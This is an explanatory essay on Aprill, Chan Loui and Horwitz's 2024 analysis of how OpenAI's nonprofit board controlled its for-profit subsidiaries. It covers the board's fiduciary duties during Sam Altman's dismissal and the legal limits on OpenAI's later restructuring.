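# Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz on the OpenAI Nonprofit Board's Control of Its For-Profit Subsidiaries

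## The article, its authors and the events behind it

"Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI" is an article by three American specialists in nonprofit law, Ellen P. Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill R. Horwitz. *Tax Notes Federal*, a weekly for tax professionals, published it on January 8, 2024. Seven weeks earlier, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI had reinstated him within days. The article concerns the legal position of that board, which governed a charity that controlled a very large business. The account of its argument below relies on the authors' own summary, *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, written for a Columbia Law School blog in March 2024.

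Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz begin by arguing that reporters, who had struggled to keep up with Altman's removal and return, were watching "the wrong actor". OpenAI was legally a set of entities that existed to carry out the purposes of a tax-exempt charity, so the charity and its purposes "should have been the star of the show". On this view, judging whether the board behaved well requires first asking what it was legally meant to protect.

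### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The board had six members on Friday, November 17, 2023. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave for the dismissal in its announcement that day was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board in doing its job. In the first sentence of the announcement, OpenAI identified the board as that of a 501(c)(3) charity governing everything OpenAI did. It also said that the independent directors held no equity.

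Brockman lost the chair and quit in protest. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, then announced that he and Altman would lead a new AI research team there, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors who were holding out resigned and reversed Altman's firing, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

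The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the dismissal had derailed a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz write that the employees' letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to make money from the sale.

On November 21, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman. It told its staff that the new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, as chair; the economist and former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer seat.

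The new board also commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of witnesses and went through more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, though hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released only a summary of these findings, and the committee that oversaw the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, so outsiders cannot check much of it. The summary came out in March 2024, a few days after the authors' blog post. They wrote both pieces without it and could say only what the directors "seemed" to be worried about.

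More evidence about Altman's candour emerged in May 2026, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early donor, had brought over OpenAI's shift towards profit-making. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that this was not true (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony concerns what Altman told an executive and does not establish what he told the board.

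### What the law requires of a charity

A nonprofit corporation has directors, contracts and a bank account like any other company, but it has no shareholders, so nobody holds a share of the profits or can sell the organisation for personal gain. Delaware, where OpenAI's founders incorporated it in 2015, calls this form "nonstock" and applies largely the same corporation statute to it as to a business. Its directors owe the same two duties as those of a business: care, which means informing themselves before deciding, and loyalty, which means putting the corporation's interests ahead of their own. OpenAI's founders formed it "for the public benefit" and not "for the private gain of any person", as quoted in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication.

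The charitable purpose defines whom and what the directors serve, a role largely filled by owners in other companies. Chan Loui (2025), in *Can OpenAI Abandon Its Non-Profit "Purpose"?*, later called it "a binding commitment made to the public". The binding version is in the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the corporation. OpenAI's certificate commits it to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which is to benefit the public. The better-known language about humanity appears in other documents, including OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which gave its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In late 2024, Chan Loui told Rob Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* that similar wording in OpenAI's California registration was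 "more aspirational" than the legal purpose.

A nonprofit is formed under state law, but federal law determines whether it pays income tax. Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code exempts organisations with charitable, scientific, educational and similar purposes, and donors to them can usually deduct their gifts. An exempt organisation may devote no more than an insubstantial part of its activities to other purposes, and none of its earnings may go to insiders as profit. A Delaware charity must also state in its certificate of incorporation that, if it closes, any assets left after paying its debts will go to another such charity or to a government for public use.

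A charity can still own a business. If it runs a shop or a factory itself, it may owe tax on the income when the trade has too little to do with its purpose. That is one reason to put a very profitable activity in a separate company, as Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs* explains. In the same interview, Chan Loui gave the example of a spaghetti factory that pays its taxes and passes its net profit up to the charity. Europe has long had such arrangements on a large scale. Eldar and Orberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business*, list Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex among the companies that foundations control.

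American law is stricter with private foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company, than with other charities. A private foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20 percent of a business's voting stock. This limit does not apply to OpenAI's nonprofit, which counts as a public charity. Aprill later argued in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the nonprofit kept this status even after the restructuring of October 2025.

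OpenAI differs from the spaghetti factory in the amount of other people's money involved. Chan Loui told Wiblin that most charities own all or nearly all of their subsidiaries, whereas outside investment in OpenAI had grown to "completely engulf the nonprofit". In its tax filings, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, reported net assets of $21.1 million at the start of 2024, the week before the article appeared. The share sale that Altman's dismissal had interrupted valued the business at about four thousand times that amount.

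If directors betray an ordinary company, its shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to benefit generally have no standing to sue, so holding its directors to account falls mainly to the state attorney general. In 2016, for instance, the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company agreed to replace some of its board members after Pennsylvania's attorney general challenged its spending. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. According to Chan Loui, Delaware's attorney general focuses on the nonprofit's governance, while California's focuses on its charitable assets, most of which are in California.

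The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, can also act. Some months after the article, Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui (2024) added in *Legal Complications Await If OpenAI Tries To Shake Off Control* that an attorney general or a court may authorise a third party, such as another charity, to bring a claim.

It is unclear how often any of them does act. During the crisis, Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, said in Lincoln Daily News' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (2023) that scholars had long found enforcement "severely lacking", but that charities mostly police themselves because a scandal would cost them donations. That incentive is not very reassuring in the case of OpenAI, which by then depended far more on investors than on donors. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz also worried about enforcement, noting that depleted budgets would make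 it hard for state and federal regulators to weigh in.

### The three authors

UCLA School of Law opened its Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits in October 2023, a month before the dismissal. Chan Loui was its founding executive director, Horwitz was its founding faculty director, and Aprill became its senior scholar in residence. The law school now mostly omits the Milken name on its website.

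Aprill is a tax scholar, an emerita professor at LMU Loyola Law School in Los Angeles who holds a lifetime achievement award from the tax section of the Association of American Law Schools. Chan Loui came from practice and, according to UCLA Law, had handled tax disputes at the oil company ARCO, helped found the group that handled them at the accounting firm Deloitte, and then advised nonprofits on incorporation, tax exemption and governance. Writing about a charity that sat above several layers of companies required both kinds of knowledge, because the structure was partly a product of tax law and partly the kind of arrangement a practising lawyer draws up for a client.

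Horwitz brought expertise in charity law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, publishes "restatements" that summarise American court decisions on a subject as a set of rules. Judges don't have to follow them but often cite them. Horwitz was the reporter, the person in charge of drafting, for the institute's first restatement on charitable nonprofit organisations, published in 2021. Horwitz has also studied hospitals for years, and found with Austin Nichols in 2022 that the services they offer still differ substantially by type of owner. This is relevant to OpenAI because its arrangement was based on the assumption that a business controlled by a charity would behave differently from one controlled by investors.

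Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) described Horwitz as a UCLA professor in May 2025. By July, when Aprill and Horwitz (2025) published *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*, Horwitz held a chair at Northwestern University's law school and kept the title of founding faculty director at the UCLA centre.

### From a tax weekly to corporate lawyers

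The article starts at page 289 of volume 182 of *Tax Notes Federal*, which ran it as a "Viewpoint", the magazine's label for commentary. Tax Analysts, a nonprofit publisher in Virginia, publishes the magazine for tax lawyers, accountants, government officials and academics. *Tax Notes Federal* has professional editors and comes out weekly, so it could publish a legal analysis of the OpenAI affair while WilmerHale was still interviewing witnesses. Most American law reviews have student editors and can take most of a year to print their long, heavily footnoted articles. UCLA Law's publication list includes both the article and the later blog post.

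Lawyers who work with charities were already discussing the case. On January 19, 2024, eleven days after the article came out, the American Bar Association's committee on exempt organisations held a panel on whether nonprofit governance could contain artificial intelligence. One speaker, who writes the Nonprofit Law Blog, doubted that the law could do much to protect charitable values from commercial goals in a venture of that size. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz were not much more hopeful. They expected protecting the charity's interests to be "a heroic task", a line Wiblin later read out as their paper's conclusion, but they still wanted some government authority to stay alert.

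Corporate lawyers approached the affair differently. Foley & Lardner's lawyers, writing in January 2024, faulted the old board for having no investor representatives and nobody else to speak for economic interests. They also doubted that the law let directors pursue the interests of "all of humanity" to the exclusion of those of the subsidiary's investors and employees. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson (2024), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, were more cautious and treated as an open question whether destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Their piece appeared on January 26 on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's blog on corporations and the capital markets.

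The authors' summary appeared on the same blog on March 5. They kept the tax law to a minimum and gave the companies plain labels, such as "Nonprofit-OpenAI" and "For-Profit-LP", so that readers used to ordinary corporate groups could always tell which entity was the charity. Foley & Lardner had been troubled that most of the board's members had no financial interest in the business, but the authors counted this in the directors' favour.

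## The board's power over the subsidiaries and its duty in using it

By 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had raised about $130 million of the $1 billion it wanted from donors, according to *OpenAI's structure raises questions about protecting its charitable mission* (Chan Loui, 2024). Its board decided that donations would not be enough and created subsidiaries that could take investors' money. A charity cannot do this itself because it has no shares to sell. Investors usually expect some control in return for their money, but OpenAI's structure was meant to leave control with the charity.

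### Control without ownership

In the simplified version that Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz describe, the group had four entities.

| Entity | Who had money in it | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) | Donors, who received no stake | Its own board |
| OpenAI GP LLC | Only the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board |
| OpenAI LP | The nonprofit, employees and early investors | OpenAI GP LLC, as general partner |
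| OpenAI LLC | OpenAI LP and Microsoft | OpenAI GP LLC, as manager |

A limited partnership such as OpenAI LP has a general partner, which runs it, and limited partners, who mainly supply money. A limited liability company (LLC) can have a manager with a similar role. OpenAI GP LLC held both positions, so whoever controlled it controlled the whole business. It was a disregarded entity, meaning that federal tax law treated it as part of the nonprofit.

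In 2023, OpenAI reorganised the lower part of the group and gave the operating business a new holding company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Control still ran through OpenAI GP LLC. The 2023 agreement with investors put it in charge of strategy, management and daily operations, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by the UK Competition and Markets Authority. Investors could vote only on matters covered by the usual investor protections. Microsoft could not appoint a director at any level. Its agreements of 2019 and 2021 had allowed it to name one to the nonprofit's board, but it never did.

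In their March 2024 summary, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz called Microsoft a "minority owner" of OpenAI LLC. OpenAI's website had used the same term until December 2023, when the company changed it to "minority economic interest", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI sneaks out website update, no longer lists Microsoft as minority owner*. Chan Loui later told 80,000 Hours that Microsoft held only a profits interest, a right to a share of the profits, and suggested that antitrust inquiries had prompted the correction. Microsoft had used the same point to answer regulators, as Bass and Nylen (2023) reported in *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder*. The correction strengthens the authors' case about formal control, since Microsoft had fewer ownership rights than they had assumed. It makes little difference to Microsoft's incentives, because press reports put its share of the profits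 at up to 49 percent.

The nonprofit did not own much of the business either. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz did not know the size of its stake. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, later used reporting from 2023 to put it at about 2 percent, plus all profits above the cap. Control with so small a stake is unusual but not unique. Eldar and Ørberg give the example of Cafédirect, a British seller of fair-trade coffee, in which a nonprofit has little or no claim to the profits but holds a "golden share" that lets it veto fundamental changes.

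Investors and employees accepted a cap on their returns and signed a partnership agreement under which the nonprofit's board would govern OpenAI LP in accordance with the charitable purpose. The operating agreement of OpenAI LLC warned investors that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so, and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The LLC had also changed its fiduciary duties by contract so that the mission came first, as Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general. Delaware gives LLCs and partnerships much more freedom to rewrite these duties than it gives ordinary corporations.

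### From purpose to duty

The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive and overrule the managers. It could also decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A great deal of money depended on that decision, because Microsoft's rights covered only pre-AGI technology.

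None of this settles how the board ought to use its power. An investment fund with the same legal control could run the business for the fund's own profit. The authors' argument that the nonprofit's board had no such freedom has three premises:

1. The certificate of incorporation fixes the nonprofit's charitable purpose.
2. The directors owe their fiduciary duties to the nonprofit in light of that purpose.
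3. The investors' agreements bind the subsidiaries to the same purpose and place them under the board.

If all three are true, the directors must put the purpose first when it conflicts with profit, even if investors lose money.

The premise about directors' duties is standard charity law. Aprill and Horwitz quote the American Law Institute's restatement, which requires directors to act in what they reasonably believe to be the charity's best interests "in light of its purposes". Growth that makes the organisation richer but takes it away from its purpose would therefore not serve its interests. A charity's documents can modify the directors' duty but not abolish it.

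The agreements matter because a parent can also owe duties to a company it controls. In 2010, for example, a federal court in Rhode Island held that a health-care system owed fiduciary duties to a hospital it controlled through a subsidiary. In *Enterprise Foundations*, the law professor Darryll Jones raises the same problem for charities that own businesses. He asks whether a tax-exempt parent must use its control for its exempt purpose or also owes something to co-owners "who are in it for the money". OpenAI's contracts largely resolve this question because its co-owners had agreed to put the purpose first. The contracts also weaken the objection from Foley & Lardner's lawyers, who doubted that directors could favour humanity over investors and employees.

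The certificate provides weaker support. It says the technology "will benefit the public" but mentions neither safety nor AGI. Chan Loui pointed out to 80,000 Hours that the purpose was to fund research, and thought OpenAI was still complying with it when it created a for-profit subsidiary. A director could use the same wording to defend a very commercial strategy, by arguing that sales pay for research and that the public benefits from using the product. Under the stricter reading in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the founders created a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. That reading relies partly on evidence of what the founders believed about commercial control of AGI.

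Suppose a new model would earn a billion dollars in its first six months, and the safety team asks the board to delay its release by six months. The board of an ordinary Delaware company could agree on the grounds that an accident would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Courts rarely second-guess that kind of judgement, but the decision must ultimately be meant to benefit shareholders. If the directors admitted that they had chosen the delay purely for the public's sake, knowing it would make shareholders permanently worse off, they would be in legal trouble.

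For the nonprofit's directors, that admission would be a good reason. They would have to ask whether releasing the model now served the charitable purpose, and they would count the lost billion only as money that could have advanced that purpose. If they concluded that an early release would harm the public more than the money would help, they would have a duty to wait.

Two conscientious directors could still disagree about whether to release the model. The duty rules out certain reasons, such as protecting the value of employees' shares for its own sake, but it often doesn't determine what the board should decide. The nonprofit lawyer Andrew Steinberg told the Associated Press that regulators look mainly at how a board reached its decision, and often defer to its judgement if no director stands to gain (Beaty 2024, *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*).

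The *Harvard Law Review*'s survey *Artificial Intelligence* describes OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic as having given their boards unusually wide discretion to resist the pressure for profit. That is accurate about the board's power, but Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz go further, arguing that a charity's directors are required, not just permitted, to put the public first when the charity's purpose demands it.

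Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz apply this reasoning to Altman's dismissal. They write in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the directors "seemed to be concerned with their increasing inability to supervise the CEO", and in particular to tell whether Altman was advancing the nonprofit's purposes. If so, they argue, the directors were acting responsibly and fulfilling their duties. The reasoning is sound, because directors who cannot trust their chief executive's account of the business cannot know whether it still serves the nonprofit's purposes.

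The board's complaint about Altman's candour and WilmerHale's finding of a breakdown of trust are fairly good evidence that the authors' condition was met. WilmerHale's view that product safety was not the cause does not weaken their argument, which depends on supervision and not on any particular danger. WilmerHale's criticism of the directors' haste is a bigger problem, because the condition covers only the directors' motive, and directors can be loyal to the purpose and still fall short of the duty of care.

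### The tax rule for joint ventures

Federal tax law also leads to much the same priority. Because it disregards OpenAI GP LLC, it treats the nonprofit itself as the general partner, in business with employees and investors. This arrangement is a joint venture, and the worry is that the charity's tax exemption will end up serving its partners' profits. The problem first became acute with hospitals. Aprill and Horwitz recount that the IRS originally forbade tax-exempt hospitals to enter such ventures, then changed its position during the 1980s and 1990s.

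In 1998 the IRS issued Revenue Ruling 98-15, on charities that put an entire hospital into a venture with a for-profit company. In one of its two hypothetical cases, the charity chooses three of the venture's five directors, the governing documents place charitable purposes above the owners' profits, and the charity keeps its tax exemption. In the other, the charity and the company choose three directors each, the documents set no such priority, and the charity loses its exemption. Aprill and Horwitz conclude from the ruling that a charity must keep majority control and put its charitable purpose first when that purpose conflicts with profit.

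On paper, OpenAI met both requirements, because the nonprofit owned the general partner outright and the agreements put the nonprofit's purpose first. The comparison with hospitals is also close, because OpenAI's nonprofit did little outside its subsidiaries and its claim to tax exemption depended heavily on their activities.

In October 2024, when OpenAI was considering a new structure, Horwitz told the Associated Press that a charity in a venture with a for-profit partner must always put its charitable purpose first if their aims conflict. According to Beaty, Horwitz added that keeping the promise to the public was a job for "the board first, and then the regulators and the court".

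Not all of this can be attributed to the January 2024 article, since Aprill and Horwitz's detailed discussion of the hospital ruling dates from 2025. The authors' summary of the article leaves out joint ventures and derives the board's duty from the certificate and from charity law. The article does refer to a related ruling, Revenue Ruling 2004-51, as Eldar and Ørberg note when they cite the article on a nonprofit parent's responsibility for its subsidiary. In that ruling, a university and a company each owned half of a business that offered video seminars to schoolteachers. The university kept its exemption, and it alone had the right to approve the curriculum and the instructors. But the seminars were only a small part of the university's activities, so the ruling resembles OpenAI's situation less than the hospital ruling does.

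The tax rule may not have given the IRS much leverage over OpenAI. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that the business had apparently made no profits, so the government might have lost little or no tax even if the exemption was undeserved. She expected the state attorneys general to matter more.

### Whether the board could use its power

In November 2023, the directors used their most straightforward power and fired Altman as CEO. Four days later, OpenAI announced that he would return. Nobody had to challenge the board's legal authority, because the employees could leave, and without them the board would have controlled a company with very little in it. The employees also stood to make a lot of money from the pending share sale if the business survived intact.

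Microsoft made the threat to leave believable by offering jobs to anyone who wanted to follow Altman. Eldar and Ørberg conclude that the board gave in to Microsoft, which "imposed its strategic direction" through Altman. The Competition and Markets Authority, which had access to both companies' internal documents, gives a better-supported account in which Microsoft had less influence. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did and had very little direct contact with the board afterwards. The regulator thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it found that executives and employees also played an important part and called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver".

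The regulator did find that Microsoft had other ways to put pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023 and was the exclusive supplier of the computing power OpenAI needed to train and run its models. In March 2025, the regulator concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. It based this partly on the new investors and computing suppliers OpenAI had found by then, so the conclusion is weaker evidence that Microsoft lacked control in 2023.

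The nonprofit had few resources to counter this. It reported assets of $19 million in its 2022 filing with California's attorney general, while its for-profit business was worth $80 billion to $90 billion. If investors had withdrawn their support in a dispute, the nonprofit could have replaced about 0.15 percent of what Microsoft alone had put in. A year after the dismissal, Chan Loui said that "the tail is wagging the dog" and doubted that the directors could act very independently. Later commentators agreed. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described another dismissal as possible in theory but extremely unlikely, and Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of one.

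OpenAI's main answer to such pressure was its promise that a majority of the directors would be independent, which it defined as holding no equity in OpenAI. Chan Loui pointed out that this definition doesn't cover a right to a share of the profits or a stake in a company that does business with OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit alleged that Altman had significant interests in several such companies. If so, Altman could gain from OpenAI's growth without holding equity in it, and would still count as independent under OpenAI's definition.

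Aprill and Horwitz discuss a wider definition in a model statute from the American Bar Association, which applies to contracts between a nonprofit and any business in which one of the nonprofit's directors has a financial interest. If OpenAI had applied the same test to its subsidiaries' contracts, the test would have covered the interests that Musk alleged. California's rule on directors with two roles is narrower because it applies only when the same person sits on both boards.

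Non-financial ties can also divide a director's loyalty. Aprill and Horwitz's 2025 paper is mostly about directors who represent someone else, such as a university's students or a subsidiary's parent company. They argue that every director owes the same duty to the charity and its purpose, whoever appointed them. They recommend that charities write conflict rules that cover more than financial interests, and that directors step aside when they cannot put the charity first. But they concede that people are often poor judges of their own loyalties, and that attorneys general concentrate on self-dealing, perhaps because it is easier to prove.

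Aprill and Horwitz cite the 2024 article for the point that even a nonvoting member can distort a board's decisions. When the article came out, Microsoft had just obtained the right to place a nonvoting observer on the nonprofit's board, which it gave up in July 2024. An observer owes the charity no duty of loyalty but hears the directors' discussions, and the directors may speak less freely about an investor whose representative is in the room.

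Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote that even the most careful arrangements "are for naught" if directors do not fulfil their duties. They discounted the employees' letter because its signatories had money at stake, and they asked government authorities to stay alert. They explain why pressure does not release directors from their duty, but give directors little help in resisting it. They also leave open whether the duty that justified dismissing Altman could also have justified taking him back four days later. If nearly the whole staff was about to move to Microsoft, directors who cared only about the charitable purpose might have concluded that his return was the best way left to serve it.

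Eldar and Ørberg propose that the nonprofit's board should be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the business. This would close the gap in OpenAI's definition of independence, since a profits interest would count. They distinguish businesses that a charity owns for income from those it controls to carry out its mission, and they place OpenAI before its restructuring in the second group. Outside investors are especially dangerous in that group, because carrying out the mission can cost them money. Eldar and Ørberg argue that American law guards against the wrong people, because it has strict rules to keep private foundations from serving their donors' business interests but does little to protect public charities, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, from investors in their subsidiaries.

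Their proposal would not have been enough in November 2023. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman were outsiders with no interest in the for-profit companies, and they still had to give way. Eldar and Ørberg recognise that a business's need for capital can give minority investors leverage over it, however independent the nonprofit's directors are. Better Society Capital, one of their British examples, lends to and invests in charities and social enterprises, and has firmer limits. A nonprofit holds 80 percent of the votes, its commercial bank shareholders can have no more than 5 percent, and the company can pay out no more than half of its accumulated profits. OpenAI also capped its investors' returns, but it needed far more money from them and had to raise it repeatedly.

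## When a charity may change its purpose or give up control

In early 2024, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz foresaw that a new board could put profit ahead of the charity by dissolving the nonprofit or by rewriting its charitable purpose to suit the business. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, they note that either step has to follow the bylaws and state law, which usually means notifying regulators. The bylaws alone were not much of an obstacle, so any real check had to come from the law on charitable assets. Under a version of the bylaws included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, only the directors could vote on dissolving the nonprofit, amending its certificate of incorporation or selling its assets.

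### Why the assets stay charitable

Whichever route a board takes, the charity's existing assets must stay devoted to charitable purposes. Federal tax law allows a fairly wide choice of those purposes. Under its rule for charities that close, for example, OpenAI's nonprofit could have left everything to a school or a church.

Delaware law is stricter than federal tax law. According to Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, Delaware case law treats a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes. Under OpenAI's original certificate, the nonprofit's property is also "irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purposes. A board that closed the nonprofit and gave its money to a church could therefore satisfy the IRS and still break Delaware law.

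Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes a 1991 Delaware decision, *Oberly v. Kirby*, which held that the people who control a charitable foundation "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The letter's signatories add that a deal that clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets does not bind the charity, even if disinterested directors approve it.

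These rules cover what a charity already owns. Chan Loui pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, an interview from February 2025, that they don't restrict a change of direction for the future in the same way. That was little help to OpenAI, because the nonprofit's most valuable assets were its control of the business and its claim on the profits, both of which it already held.

### The two wordings of the purpose

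In their March 2024 summary, the authors quoted OpenAI's 2015 certificate, which gave the nonprofit's purpose as the research, development and distribution of AI technology and said it would seek to make the technology open source "when applicable". OpenAI had already replaced this wording in an amended certificate, which Not for Private Gain dates to April 23, 2020. The amended certificate changed the nonprofit's specific purpose to "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. It also mentioned developing the technology safely, and it replaced the open-source commitment with a looser one to distribute the technology for the public benefit. By February 2025, Chan Loui and Horwitz were quoting the new version.

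Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz understated their own case about the directors' duty by using the 2015 certificate's wording. Unlike that version, the certificate in force when the board dismissed Altman mentioned both AGI and safety, so directors had less room to defend a very commercial strategy.

The change also affects what the nonprofit could lawfully become. Under the 2015 wording, a nonprofit that only made grants to AI researchers would have been pursuing its stated purpose, whether or not it controlled a company. Developing the technology was also a stated aim, so a shortage of capital would have directly threatened the purpose. The 2020 purpose is an outcome for humanity, and research is one means of achieving it. Control of a leading AI developer is a more obvious way to secure that outcome than grants alone.

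Many charities' certificates have a catch-all clause that allows any lawful charitable purpose, which makes later changes easier. Chan Loui noted that OpenAI's had no such clause. She guessed that OpenAI adopted the stricter purpose when it brought in large investors. The date roughly fits, since Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in 2019.

OpenAI has changed the mission statements in its tax filings much more freely. Fortune (2026) counted six changes in nine filings, and the last change removed all references to safety. These changes did not amend the certificate.

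### OpenAI's plan and the case against it

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. It would issue ordinary shares and adopt OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to pursue charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science".

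OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but by late 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and investors at that scale wanted conventional shares. In October 2024 OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a for-profit within two years, according to the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent to California's attorney general.

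Chan Loui and Horwitz answered the plan in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). They explain that a charity typically needs a court's approval to redirect its assets to a new purpose, and that the attorney general takes part in the process. The court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the charity may adopt a new purpose, but only one as near as possible to the old. Lawyers call this doctrine *cy près*, from the Norman French for "as near".

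Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is neither illegal nor impossible. Nor is it wasteful, since a purpose is wasteful when a charity has more assets than it needs, and OpenAI complained that it had too few. The remaining ground for changing the purpose is impracticability, which Chan Loui and Horwitz call "ill-defined and rarely applied". They doubt that a court would find the purpose impracticable just because investors disliked its constraints.

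They also thought the plan would fail the nearness requirement, because grants for health care, education and science can do a lot of good but have little to do with AGI. Chan Loui suspected that OpenAI was following the example of nonprofit hospitals and health insurers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. Attorneys general allowed those conversions on condition that the charitable assets went to grantmaking foundations. But those foundations had to focus on health, so they stayed much closer to the original purpose than OpenAI's nonprofit would have. According to Chan Loui, Horwitz, who has studied the conversions, warns that some of the foundations should have received far more money.

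The coalition behind the petition argues that OpenAI broke the law in 2020 when it amended its purpose to drop its open-source commitment, and that donations made before the change still had to serve the old purpose. Chan Loui and Horwitz do not discuss that amendment, but their test would presumably apply to it. The new purpose was probably close enough to the old one, since both are about AI that benefits the public. It is less clear whether OpenAI had adequate grounds for changing its purpose at all.

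OpenAI could have replied that it was not changing the nonprofit's purpose in 2024 either, only exchanging one of the nonprofit's assets for another. Its announcement does not mention amending the certificate, and Chan Loui was unsure whether OpenAI had even recognised the legal hurdle. A charity can sell a business without changing its purpose, provided that the sale serves that purpose. But if the nonprofit's purpose stayed the same, it would have had to spend its new wealth on making AGI benefit humanity, and general grants to schools and clinics would not have qualified.

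Chan Loui and Horwitz accept this. They write that the nonprofit need not remain the parent company, and they set three conditions for a lawful separation:

1. It must receive fair market value for its assets, including compensation for losing control and a share of the value that OpenAI expects to create. It should also insist on enough liquid resources to operate, because a foundation cannot make grants with shares that it cannot sell.
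2. More than half of its directors must have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. Chan Loui worried that it would otherwise become a typical corporate foundation, which might give money to a customer's favourite charity to help the company's marketing.
3. Its new work should include monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

### Whether nonprofit control made the purpose impracticable

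OpenAI's best argument was that a charity cannot do much about AGI once its company has fallen behind. In its Charter, a statement of principles that Not for Private Gain quotes, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. If staying at the cutting edge costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors will not pay while a charity is in charge, then nonprofit control makes the purpose impracticable. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described a public charity as the "vehicle" that its founders had thought most effective for the mission, which makes it easy to argue that the charity structure can be replaced when it stops working.

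Chan Loui and Horwitz reply in Bloomberg Law that the purpose is "to protect humanity, not to win the race to achieving AGI". Chan Loui adds in the interview that nothing in the certificate makes OpenAI an AGI development company, and that developing AGI would not be enough to earn a tax exemption anyway, since ordinary companies are also trying to build it.

The 2020 wording and the Charter both support them. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. That promise would make no sense if the purpose were for OpenAI to build AGI itself.

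Still, their reply does not fully answer the argument, because building AGI could be necessary to achieve the purpose even if it is not the purpose itself. If nobody outside the leading companies can influence how AGI turns out, a charity that lets its company fall behind will fail to achieve its purpose.

But that is an even better argument for keeping control. According to the same sentence in the Charter, policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. A separated nonprofit would have had little else except grants. The watchdog role that Chan Loui and Horwitz propose has the same weakness. Chan Loui said it might be the best approximation of the old purpose but conceded that it was "definitely not the same".

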